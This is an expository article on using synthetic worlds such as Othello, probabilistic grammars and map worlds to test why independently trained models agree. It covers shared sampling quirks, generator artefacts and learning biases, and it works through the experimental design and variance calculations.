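# Synthetic worlds with known rules as tests of why independently trained models agree

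## Why agreement between models is hard to interpret

In machine-learning research, a synthetic world is a small artificial domain whose rules the experimenter knows completely, such as a board game, a table of invented people or a made-up grammar. Researchers train models on data from these domains because any answer can be checked against the rules. Synthetic worlds also help researchers study what they can infer about the world when two separately trained models give the same answer.

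When two separately trained models give the same answer, that answer is often right. But they can also share a mistake, either because they picked it up from the same dataset or because they learn in the same way. The matching answers alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

### Training, seeds and the trust in agreement

The models are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network on a sample means adjusting its parameters a little at a time so that its predictions better fit the examples in a finite dataset. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

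A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, mainly the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. Training on the same data with a different seed produces a different network. *PolyPythias* (2025), a public collection for studying this effect, added 45 training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied starting values and data order separately. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of combining several models, and varying data order helped slightly more.

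"Independently trained" means only that the models come from separate runs with different seeds. The runs may use the same data, which would make them much less independent than a court would want two witnesses to be.

People still rely on agreement between models because combining models can improve accuracy. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. This is the rationale for ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models, and for the newer practice of asking a panel of language models to judge another model's work. Developers often keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) spells out the hope that models from different companies, trained on different data,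 make different errors.

When models tend to make the same errors, a panel of them provides less information than its size suggests. In one study, nine judges supplied only about as much information as two independent ones. According to Hossain and colleagues, if the errors of n judges have an average correlation r, the panel carries about as much statistical information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The errors of their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still 93% accurate, but the second and third votes added little to the first.

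Voting can also be less accurate than relying on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Common training data could explain this, as could an undisclosed common ancestor or, for some of the questions, a mistake in the answer key. Hossain and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained the errors shared by the frontier models they used as judges. Adjusting for difficulty changed little, and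 they concluded that their experiment does not identify the cause.

### Five causes of agreement

Othello is a useful example for laying out the possible causes because its rules are short. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games, which are lists of squares. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

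The world here is the rules of Othello. The generator is the world plus a way of producing games from it. Li and colleagues used two generators with the same world. One was human experts playing championship games, which gave about 140,000 games, and the other was a program producing random legal games, which gave 20 million for training. The sample is the finite file of games on which a model trains, and it is always a tiny fraction of what the generator could produce. *Othello is solved* (Takizawa, 2023) estimates that there are roughly 10⁵⁸ possible game records, so 20 million games are about two in every 10⁵¹.

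Ground truth is the right answer computed from either the world or the generator. The two answers can differ because the world's rules determine whether a move is legal, while the generator determines how often it occurs.

Suppose two models agree that D3 is a legal move. They may both have learned the true structure of the game. If so, both treat D3 as legal because a disc there would trap two white ones, and both would judge similar moves correctly in positions that neither was trained on.

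Two models may also agree because they share a sampling quirk, a regularity that appears in one sample by chance and would not recur in a fresh one. Well before the middle of a game, nearly every possible sequence of moves appears at most once in a file of 20 million games. If D3 is legal after some rare opening but no game in the file continues that way, two models trained on that file may both rate D3 too low. A new sample of 20 million games would have gaps in different places.

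A generator artefact is a regularity that comes from how the data were produced rather than from the rules. It is harder to eliminate because it recurs in separately generated datasets. Othello experts tend to avoid certain squares beside an empty corner, since a disc there can give the opponent the corner, so two models trained on entirely different expert games may both treat a legal move there as illegal. Li and colleagues created an artefact on purpose by removing every game that opened with C5, one of the four legal first moves. Two models trained on the remaining games could easily make the same mistake of treating C5 as an illegal opening. Even random play has artefacts. Li and colleagues describe their random games as drawn uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which represent all complete games. Under that scheme, a move that leads to many complete games appears more often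 than one that leads to few, though the rules treat the two alike.

Learning bias is the tendency of the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or the length of training to favour some solutions regardless of the training sample. For example, a network design might learn short captures easily and long diagonal ones badly. Two networks with this design, trained on games from different files and different players, would both reject a move that is legal only because it captures five discs along a diagonal.

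The remaining explanation for agreement is chance. The four opening moves are equivalent by symmetry, so two models that have learned the rules perfectly and break ties arbitrarily will choose the same first move a quarter of the time.

Several causes can contribute to one answer, and how they are labelled depends on the question. For example, avoiding the squares beside a corner is an artefact if the question is which moves are legal, but true structure if the question is what an expert would play. When two models give the same wrong answer, true structure can't explain that answer, but any of the other four causes still could.

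### Why natural text leaves the causes mixed

For natural text, the world is whatever people write about, and the generator includes everything that determines what people write, publish, copy and collect. Nobody can specify either one. Ground truth is available only for some questions, such as exam questions with answer keys. An answer key can show that two models are both wrong, but not why. For other questions, a researcher may have only the models' agreement to go on.

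Researchers also can't draw a second, independent corpus, because there is only one internet. They can split a collection of web pages so that no page appears in both halves, but the halves will still share authors, popular misconceptions and many copied passages. The split therefore removes some sampling quirks but not the generator artefacts. If both models also have the same architecture and training recipe, they share learning bias too. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) makes the more general point that in real-world settings the world, the data and the model are entangled, and varying one of them alone is difficult.

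More data and better models would not make agreement between models easy to interpret. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) point out in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that language models fitting the data-generating distribution perfectly would all be the same model. But they would agree because they had all matched that distribution, including its errors. If a misconception is more common in print than its correction, they would all repeat it in the same proportion.

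### The same outputs, different insides

Researchers compare networks' internal representations as well as their outputs. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. The raw numbers of two networks are not comparable, so researchers usually check whether inputs whose representations are close together in one network also have representations that are close together in the other.

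Two models can give nearly the same outputs and still have different internal representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) for a broad family that includes ordinary language models. In these models each input x has a vector f(x), each possible answer y has a vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two such models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, then under a mild condition a linear map turns one model's representations into the other's, but nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee this. When the answer vectors are very long, almost all the probability goes to the answer whose direction is closest to f(x). Shuffling the answers' directions and moving the inputs along with them then barely changes the outputs, because each input is still closest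 to its own answer. But the answers now have different neighbours, and for some shuffles no linear map restores the old arrangement. As the vectors get longer, the difference in outputs shrinks towards zero while the difference in representations remains.

In Othello terms, two models might list nearly the same legal moves although only one of them computes anything resembling a board.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

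The best-known claim that internal agreement reflects truth comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different media, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, meaning a representation of the joint probabilities of the events that produce the data. The name alludes to Plato's cave. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows of one world, and good enough models of either should recover that world.

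Huh and colleagues propose three mechanisms that would make models agree. Each additional task rules out some representations, so a model trained on many tasks has fewer to choose from. A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, larger ones more strongly, which steers them towards the same choice among the solutions that fit the data. This preference is itself a learning bias. It leads models to the truth if the truth is simple, and Huh and colleagues appeal to the idea that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. But if the true rule is messy, the same preference would lead models to make the same errors.

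"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If it learns this optimally, the similarity it computes for observations a and b equals, up to a constant, log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and each of these identifies the event uniquely, then pictures and captions have the same co-occurrence probabilities, and a vision model and a language model arrive at the same similarities.

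The argument depends heavily on the premise that observations preserve information about the world. Huh and colleagues grant that real observations lose some of it, and that no picture conveys a belief in the freedom of speech. Real models also learn co-occurrences only among events that somebody recorded. If photographers and writers both record weddings more readily than washing-up, image and text models can converge on that bias, which then looks like a feature of reality.

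For their main measurement, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia and counted how many of an item's nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model had in common. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether that is strong alignment with noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

Researchers disagree about what, if anything, converges. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap among ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that the two kinds of model share only coarse categories. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks get inflated similarity scores, and that after correction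 the global trend largely disappears while local neighbourhoods still match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis, reporting that the pattern of which items connect to which also converges globally, though distances converge much less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the disagreement to similarity measures of different strength. They argue that the drop Koepke and colleagues saw comes at least partly from holding the number of neighbours at ten while the pool grew, that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself erase a trend, and that the global measure of You and colleagues mostly repeats a local one. They conclude that whether models converge globally is still an open question.

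Settling that would still leave the question of cause. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) sensibly ranks the evidence: models that converge on one shared dataset may only be getting better at its quirks, so convergence across different datasets is stronger evidence, and convergence across different media is stronger still. Using different datasets deals with sampling quirks but not with learning bias, and the datasets can still share artefacts. Alexei Efros, a critic of the hypothesis, similarly objects in the same article that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

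*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from four real models. Words on related topics clustered robustly in three of them, but disguised synonyms did so in only one. That looks more like shared word statistics than shared meaning, but the researchers say they lack the data to decide.

### Worlds that an experimenter can redraw

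In a synthetic world, the experimenter can compute the right answers and generate unlimited new data. This lets them change one suspected cause of agreement while holding the others fixed. Five kinds of synthetic world recur in this research.

Board games such as Othello and chess have exact rules and a hidden state, the position on the board, which determines which moves can come next but never appears in the game transcripts. For invented biographies, a program writes sentences from a table of made-up people and their birthdays, towns and employers. These facts are arbitrary, so a model can learn them only from its training text.

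A probabilistic grammar is a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability. It generates strings of symbols, and the experimenter can calculate the probability of every continuation.

In map worlds, models receive questions about a geography but not the map itself. Park used the coordinates of 5,075 real cities to generate seven kinds of geometric problem, such as finding the distance between two cities. The models receive city numbers and answers, never the coordinates. Arithmetic worlds, such as addition that wraps around at a fixed number like hours on a clock, can be small enough to list in full, so the experimenter knows exactly which sums the sample left out.

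## Choosing a world and computing its right answers

To test why models agree, an experimenter first chooses a world based on how detailed the right answers need to be. A list of the legal moves is enough to check whether two models both make illegal moves in Othello. But to check whether both overrate the same legal move, the experimenter needs the exact probability of that move, which in some worlds nobody can compute.

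### Four levels of ground truth

The least demanding level is the set of allowed continuations. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) express this set for chess as a function W, which takes the moves so far and returns the moves that the rules permit next. A game is valid if every move is in the set that W returns for the moves before it. The experimenter has to compute W for the units that the model predicts. In Balogh and Jelasity's models, a move such as e2e4 consists of two units, the starting square and the destination, so the right answers for the first unit are the squares that hold a piece with a legal move.

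The next level is the hidden state, such as the position in a board game or the city coordinates in Park's map world. Researchers compare it with the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. Balogh and Jelasity's probe sorts each of the 64 squares on a chessboard into one of 13 classes (six piece types for each side, plus empty). These classes cover most of the hidden state in chess, but they omit whether a player may castle, which depends on whether the king and rook have moved. Two games can therefore reach the same arrangement of pieces and still allow different moves.

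The exact probability of each move depends on the generator as well as the rules. If a program picks uniformly among the legal moves at every turn, each of k legal moves has probability 1/k. For expert play, researchers can only estimate these probabilities from game records.

Small details of a random generator can also make move probabilities differ from 1/k. If the program instead draws uniformly from all complete games, as Li and colleagues describe for Othello, the exact probability of an early move can't be computed in practice because there are too many games to count. Balogh and Jelasity removed every chess game longer than 150 moves, including random ones, so moves that tend to shorten the game have a probability above 1/k in the remaining games.

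The last level is isolated facts, such as the birthdays in a table of invented people, where the experimenter looks up the right answer. Because these facts are arbitrary, a model can't work out the ones its sample left out. If two models agree on such left-out facts more often than chance would predict, true structure can't be the reason.

| World and generator | Allowed continuations | Hidden state | Exact probabilities |
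|---|---|---|---|
| Board game, random play | Legal moves | Position | Yes, if the program draws each move uniformly |
| Board game, expert play | Legal moves | Position | No |
| Probabilistic grammar | Every word that can come next | Tree of rules behind the sentence | Yes |
| Map questions | One right answer per question | Coordinates | Yes, the right answer has probability 1 |
| Invented biographies | The entry in the table | None beyond the table | Yes, for a question with one answer |

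### Working out probabilities in a small grammar

A probabilistic grammar starts from the symbol S and rewrites symbols until only words are left. Here is a grammar with four rules that involve a choice:

- S → N V, with probability 0.8
- S → V N, with probability 0.2
- V → swim, with probability 0.75
- V → fish, with probability 0.25

The symbol N always becomes the word "fish". The first rule produces statements such as "fish swim", and the second produces commands such as "swim fish".

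The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the rules that produced it. "Fish swim" has probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and "swim fish" has 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. "Fish fish" can be a statement that fish go fishing (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2) or a command telling fish to do so (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05), so its total probability is 0.25. The hidden state is the tree of rules, which can't always be determined from the words. Given "fish fish", the probability that it is a statement is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

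A causal language model predicts each word from the words before it. The right answer comes from prefix probabilities. The prefix probability of some opening words is the total probability of all sentences that begin with them, and the probability of the next word is a ratio of two of these:

P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = P(sentence begins w₁ … wᵢ) / P(sentence begins w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Sentences beginning with "fish" have a total probability of 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. The probability of "swim" after "fish" is therefore 0.6 / 0.85, or about 0.71.

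Adding up sentences like this is impossible when a grammar can produce infinitely many. In 1995, Andreas Stolcke published an efficient method that avoids listing the sentences. It processes a sentence from left to right and keeps running totals for partly completed rules.

A masked language model fills in a missing word using the words on both sides. Suppose the first word is missing and the second is "fish", so the gap could hold an N or a V. For each symbol, the outside probability α is the probability that the grammar produces the rest of the sentence with that symbol in the gap. For N it is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, because the sentence must be a statement whose verb is "fish". For V it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, because the sentence must be a command. The two symbols are therefore equally likely.

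The inside probability β is the probability that a symbol turns into a particular word. It is 1 for N becoming "fish" and 0.25 for V becoming "fish". The probability that the missing word is "fish" is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Without the second word as a clue, this probability would have been 0.85.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, derived the general formula, where j and k run over the symbols that could stand directly above the missing word:

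P(wᵢ | all other words) = Σⱼ βⱼ(i,i) · αⱼ(i,i) / Σₖ αₖ(i,i)

The fraction is the probability that symbol j fills the gap. The grammar is context-free, so once the symbol above a word is fixed, the neighbouring words give no further information about that word. The formula can therefore multiply the fraction by a simple inside probability.

These probabilities also give the best score that any model can reach in the long run. The usual score for a causal model is perplexity, exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)) over n words, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. For the fish grammar, the true probabilities give a perplexity of about 1.6.

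### A grammar of 2.5 million rules

Jumelet and Zuidema applied both calculations to a grammar that produces text resembling English. They started from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books and used state splitting, which divides broad grammatical classes into narrower ones and keeps a division only if it makes the sentences considerably more probable. The number of symbols grew from 96 to 718, and the resulting grammar had 2.5 million rules, 2.22 million of which turn a symbol into a word.

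They used this grammar to generate 7.5 million training sentences, a total of 97 million words and punctuation marks. Their evaluation set includes the sentence "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king."

For causal prediction, the best possible perplexity was 183.1, and a small GPT-2 model with 12.7 million parameters reached 192.8, about 5% higher. For masked prediction, the best possible value was 63.9 (using an equivalent score, since masked probabilities don't multiply to give the probability of a sentence). Three small masked models, based on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, scored 71.1 to 71.9, or 11 to 13% higher. GPT-2 therefore came closer to its optimum than the masked models did, which nobody could have told from the raw scores without the grammar.

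The causal result is less certain than the masked one. The software for prefix probabilities was so slow that Jumelet and Zuidema computed only 1,100 of them. They also limited sentences to between 6 and 25 words, although the grammar has no such limits, so a model that learned them could in principle score slightly better than 183.1.

The grammar also still differs noticeably from English. When Jumelet and Zuidema trained a GPT-2 model on the original book sentences, its perplexity was 115.0, even though it had far fewer sentences to learn from. They conclude that the grammar had lost some of the cues that make real text predictable.

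A more important gap, for the question of why models agree, is that the study measures how far each model is from the truth but not whether the models err in the same direction. In the fish grammar, the true probability of a second "fish" after "fish" is 0.29. A model that estimates 0.35 and one that estimates 0.24 have almost the same perplexity, although their errors go in opposite directions. Two models that both estimate 0.35 would also have the same perplexity, but they would share an error.

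To tell these cases apart, a researcher would compute the difference between each model's log probability and the true one for every word, and correlate the differences across models. Jumelet and Zuidema computed such differences for DeBERTa, averaged by part of speech, but didn't compare them with another model's. They released the grammar, the corpus and the trained models, so somebody else could make the comparison. Even if the correlation were high, its cause would be unclear, because the models trained on the same corpus and could share both its sampling quirks and a learning bias.

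### Sample size, test items and redrawn rules

The size of the world has to suit the size of the sample. If the sample is too large for the world, it has hardly any sampling quirks for models to share. The fish grammar has only three sentences, so in a sample of 10 million the frequency of each would typically be within about 0.02 percentage points of its true probability. If the sample is too small, models make most of their errors because they haven't learned the rules. Othello avoids both problems because every game uses the same few rules, while even a huge sample contains almost none of the possible games.

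Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar also allows for quirks. The corpus contains about 44 words for every word-producing rule, but word frequencies are so uneven that many of those rules must have come up rarely or never. Fewer than 24,000 of the grammar's 54,497 different words appeared at least five times in the training corpus. The researchers replaced the rest with a placeholder and left them out of the scoring. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a study of shared quirks would do better to keep those rare words, because chance affects their frequencies most.

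Training on samples of several sizes shows how much data models need to learn the rules. Jumelet and Zuidema varied the training set from 10,000 to 7.5 million sentences. The masked models stopped improving at about 500,000 sentences, while the causal models kept getting closer to the optimum.

Test items should not appear in the training data. Otherwise two models may agree on an item only because both memorised it. Jumelet and Zuidema allowed sentences to repeat within the training corpus but kept every training sentence out of the test corpus. The test corpus therefore contains too few common sentences, because a sentence that is almost certain to appear in 7.5 million training examples can almost never be a test item.

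In board games, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a new sequence may end in a position that appeared many times in a model's training data. If the experiment is about the hidden state, the experimenter should hold out positions as well as sequences. For isolated facts, the experimenter has to test with reworded questions, since no model could learn a fact that was missing from its training data.

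Ideally, the experimenter can also change the rules, because a result from one set of rules may depend on a peculiarity of that set. Suppose a network tends to expect short phrases before long ones. In a grammar where short phrases usually come first, this learning bias looks like knowledge of the rules. If the experimenter reverses the order in half of the grammars, the same bias produces errors in that half.

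Some artificial grammars, such as the Random Hierarchy Model, have randomly drawn rules, so an experimenter can draw new ones. Othello has only one standard set of rules. An experimenter can invent variants, but no experts have played them, so the experimenter can't compare expert games with random ones. The map world is in between. Its coordinates come from real cities, but Park could add 100 invented ones in the Atlantic Ocean and calculate the right answer to every question about them.

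### What a model can learn from examples alone

Even in a world with a perfect answer key, it may be unreasonable to expect a model to learn all the rules from examples. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that knows a list of possible languages, each a set of strings. The learner sees the strings of one language one at a time, in any order, and eventually sees all of them. Nobody tells it which strings are not in the language. To succeed, it must eventually guess the right language and never change its guess again. Gold proved that for many classes of languages, including the regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise, no learner can succeed on every language in the class.

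Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain the proof using sets of integers in place of languages. In a simplified version, the possible sets are "all integers from a upwards", for every integer a, and "all integers". An adversary shows the learner 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner has to guess this eventually, because the list could continue that way forever. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner guesses something else infinitely many times.

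Guessing "all integers" from the start doesn't help either. If the true set is "from 0 upwards", no example will show that the guess is too large. A chess model has a similar problem because a file of legal games contains no moves labelled as illegal.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can always achieve a more modest goal, which is to produce new strings that belong to the language without having to name it. In the example with integers, a learner that has seen 7 can safely produce 8, since every set that contains 7 also contains 8. Their theorem covers every countable list of languages, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step, the learner searches a growing stretch of the list for languages that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language that also fits. It then generates from the last of these in the list. After some finite time, that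 language is always the true one or a part of it, although the learner can't tell when this point has come.

Balogh and Jelasity use this result to justify soundness as the target for chess models. A model is sound if, after every valid sequence of moves that doesn't end the game, the move it chooses is legal. Testing can disprove soundness by finding one illegal move, but it can't prove soundness with any finite number of legal ones. Whether a model is sound also depends on how it chooses moves. A model that always plays its most probable move can be sound while giving illegal moves a combined probability of 40%.

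A sound model can still miss most of what the rules allow. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that is meant to produce positive integers but only produces powers of 10. It makes no mistakes but leaves out almost all the positive integers. The paper presents a simpler algorithm for a guarantee that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei had already proved. When the valid strings are ranked by importance, the algorithm produces at least half of them, in the long run, before they appear in the data. If the algorithm may make random choices and the adversary that supplies the data can't react to them, the best possible guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

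In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied a large class of models, including next-word predictors, that learn from randomly drawn examples. They proved that for most collections of languages, no such model can be guaranteed to eventually produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones. This guarantee becomes possible if the model also receives examples of invalid strings. An experimenter looking for shared errors should therefore check for legal moves that both models leave out, as well as illegal moves that both make.

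These impossibility results are easy to overstate. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that Gold's theorem is about classes of languages, not the complexity of any single language. For example, a learner that always guesses English learns English perfectly. The theorem also requires the learner to succeed on every possible order of examples, including perverse ones.

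A program usually generates the examples in a synthetic world, which changes what can be learned from them. Heinz (2010), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, explains that a learner that only has to handle examples from a computable process can in principle identify any language that has a grammar. The learner goes through a list of all grammars until one fits, which takes far too long in practice. Balogh and Jelasity call it theoretically impossible to learn a model that is both sound and complete. That claim is too strong for random games produced by a program, though soundness is still the more realistic target.

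The remaining difficulty is that samples are finite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two languages, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. No fixed number of examples is guaranteed to distinguish them, since the examples might all have even length. In chess, White may castle queenside even if Black attacks the square b1. If a file of games never includes this situation, it fits the real rules and a version that forbids the move equally well. Two models trained on the file may both judge the move correctly, but they can't have learned from the games which version is true. If models with many different seeds keep agreeing on such cases, the likely cause is a learning bias, even when their answer is right.

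## Deciding what the models share and what is redrawn

After choosing the world and computing its right answers, the experimenter decides what each pair of models will share. A sensible first pair differs only in its seeds, so any of the five causes could explain why the two models agree. The experimenter then trains more pairs that also differ in the sample, the way of drawing the data, the architecture or the rules, changing one at a time, and checks which change makes the agreement disappear.

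Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues ran part of this comparison on natural data in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021). They trained image classifiers on small photographs from ten classes and separately varied the starting values, the order of the examples and the sample. The models got about 34% of the test images wrong in every condition. Two models with different starting values disagreed on 34.8% of the images when trained on separate samples and on 30.7% when trained on the same one. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least 45%. So the models shared many errors even without a common sample, and having one added a few more. The experiment can't show what caused the errors they shared without a common sample, because the separate samples were halves of one photograph collection and the models had the same architecture.

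### What each cause predicts

The table shows how each difference between the two models should affect an agreement. It leaves out chance agreement, which occurs at roughly the same rate in every column.

| Cause of agreement | Only the seeds differ | Separate samples | Data drawn in different ways | Different architecture or training length | Different rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True structure | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Each model is right under its own rules |
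| Sampling quirk | Stays | Disappears | Disappears | Mostly stays | Disappears |
| Generator artefact | Stays | Stays | Disappears | Mostly stays | Stays only if the new data have the same artefact |
| Learning bias | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes | Both models lean the same way, even where that is wrong |

Suppose two Othello models both rate D3 too low in some position. If models trained on separate files of expert games don't share this error, it came from the particular games sampled. If they do share it, but a model trained on random games doesn't, it came from the way experts play. If the model trained on random games also makes the error, but a model with a different architecture doesn't, it came from a learning bias in the original architecture.

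Changing how the data are drawn also changes the sample, so the right comparison is with a pair of models trained on separate samples from one generator. Otherwise the experimenter might mistake a sampling quirk for an artefact.

The architecture column is the least reliable. All the architectures in a study may share a bias, such as the preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues describe, and switching between them won't reveal it. One architecture can also miss a quirk of the sample that another learns easily, which makes the quirk look like a learning bias. To catch this, the experimenter has to train both architectures on both samples.

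Training length matters because agreement can rise and fall during a run. In *PolyPythias*, agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, then settled at about 0.5. The change can be sharper when models train on separate samples. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that two models of a random grammar stayed close until they began to memorise their own training sets.

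### Redrawing the rules

As in the earlier example of short and long phrases, reversing a rule about word order can expose a learning bias that happens to favour the right answer. It also shows how strong the bias is. Models that relied only on the bias would always be right in the original grammar and never in the reversed one. If models score 95% and 75%, they have mostly learned the rule from the data, but the 20-point gap shows that they also favour one order.

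In *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) tested six such rules at once. Each rule has a switch that reverses the order of two parts of a sentence, such as the verb and its object, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible grammars. They generated 100,000 sentences and rewrote each one under all 64 grammars, so the corpora differed only in word order. They divided each corpus into ten sets and trained two models on each set, for a total of 1,280 models. One was a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time.

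The LSTMs did about equally well on every grammar, while the transformers did clearly better on some than on others. This preference held on average over ten sets of sentences and depended on the architecture, so it fits the table's description of a learning bias. It didn't match human languages, since the best scores came with object-verb-subject order, which very few human languages use. *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024), which reuses these grammars, explains that the 64 corpora are equally probable under their own grammars, so only the model's biases can make one harder to predict than another.

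These biases can change with the amount of training data, even within one architecture. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, trained transformers on 192 artificial languages, again with ten separate splits of the data for each. With 5 MB of text, subject-object-verb languages were the easiest on average and verb-subject-object languages the hardest. With 10 MB, the three orders that put the verb before the subject were the easiest. Some preferences were steadier. At 5 MB, relative clauses before the noun were easier than relative clauses after it in all sixteen comparisons, by 4 to 7 points of perplexity.

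The sample size therefore has to stay the same across conditions, or a change in learning bias could be mistaken for the effect of a fresh sample. Arzt and colleagues also suspect that some of the preference comes from where unpredictable words fall in a grammar without meaning. If so, the same architecture could favour different word orders in another synthetic world. The choice of test items also matters because, according to *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025), biases show up more clearly on sentences longer than those in the training data.

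### How much of a shared error comes from the sample

A shared error can have several causes at once, so it helps to measure how much the sample contributes. For one context, such as a particular series of opening moves, and one possible continuation, let p be the continuation's true probability under the generator and f the probability that a trained model gives it. The model's error is f − p. The product of two models' errors is positive if they err in the same direction and negative if they err in opposite directions. The expected value of this product is a measure of shared error.

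A model's output depends on its sample S and its seed. Let m(S) be the average output of models trained on S, over all seeds. Let b be the average error over all samples and seeds, so the average of m(S) over all samples is p + b.

If two models have separate samples and different seeds, their errors are independent. The expected product is then the product of the two average errors:

E[(f₁ − p)(f₂ − p)] = b · b = b²

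If they share a sample, only their seeds differ once S is fixed. The expected product for that sample is (m(S) − p)². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so averaging over samples gives:

E[(f₁ − p)(f₂ − p)] = E[(m(S) − p)²] = b² + Var(m(S))

The difference between the two results, Var(m(S)), is the effect of sharing a sample. It is the variance between samples after averaging over seeds.

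For example, suppose p = 0.5 and the context appears 100 times in each sample. The learner outputs 0.8 times the observed frequency, plus 0.06. Its average output is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.46, so b = −0.04 and b² = 0.0016. The observed frequency has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025, and scaling it by 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.64 × 0.0025 = 0.0016. The expected shared error is therefore 0.0016 for separate samples and 0.0032 for a shared one, so half of the shared error in the second case comes from the sample.

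Suppose the continuation happens to follow 60 times out of 100 in one sample and 45 times in another. Two models trained on the first sample both give it a probability of 0.54, which is too high. A model trained on the second gives it 0.42, which is too low.

The sample accounts for less of the shared error as the context gets more common. Its share is 80% if the context appears 25 times and 20% if it appears 400 times. A study that averages only over common contexts could easily make sampling quirks seem almost irrelevant.

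Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, call Var(m(S)) the variance due to sampling. They estimated it for small image classifiers by training 100 networks of each size, with ten samples and ten seeds per sample. As the networks got wider, the variance due to sampling rose slowly and levelled off, while the variance between seeds fell. By the formula above, networks trained on the same sample therefore shared more of their deviation from the average output as they got wider. Neal and colleagues had only one dataset for each task, so they drew their samples repeatedly from it and used its labels as the truth. In a synthetic world, the experimenter can draw fresh samples and compute p.

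### Seeds, artefacts and other architectures

Variation between seeds makes each model less accurate but doesn't add to the shared error of two models with different seeds. In the example, if the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single model's expected squared error rises from 0.0032 to 0.0057, while the shared error stays at 0.0032.

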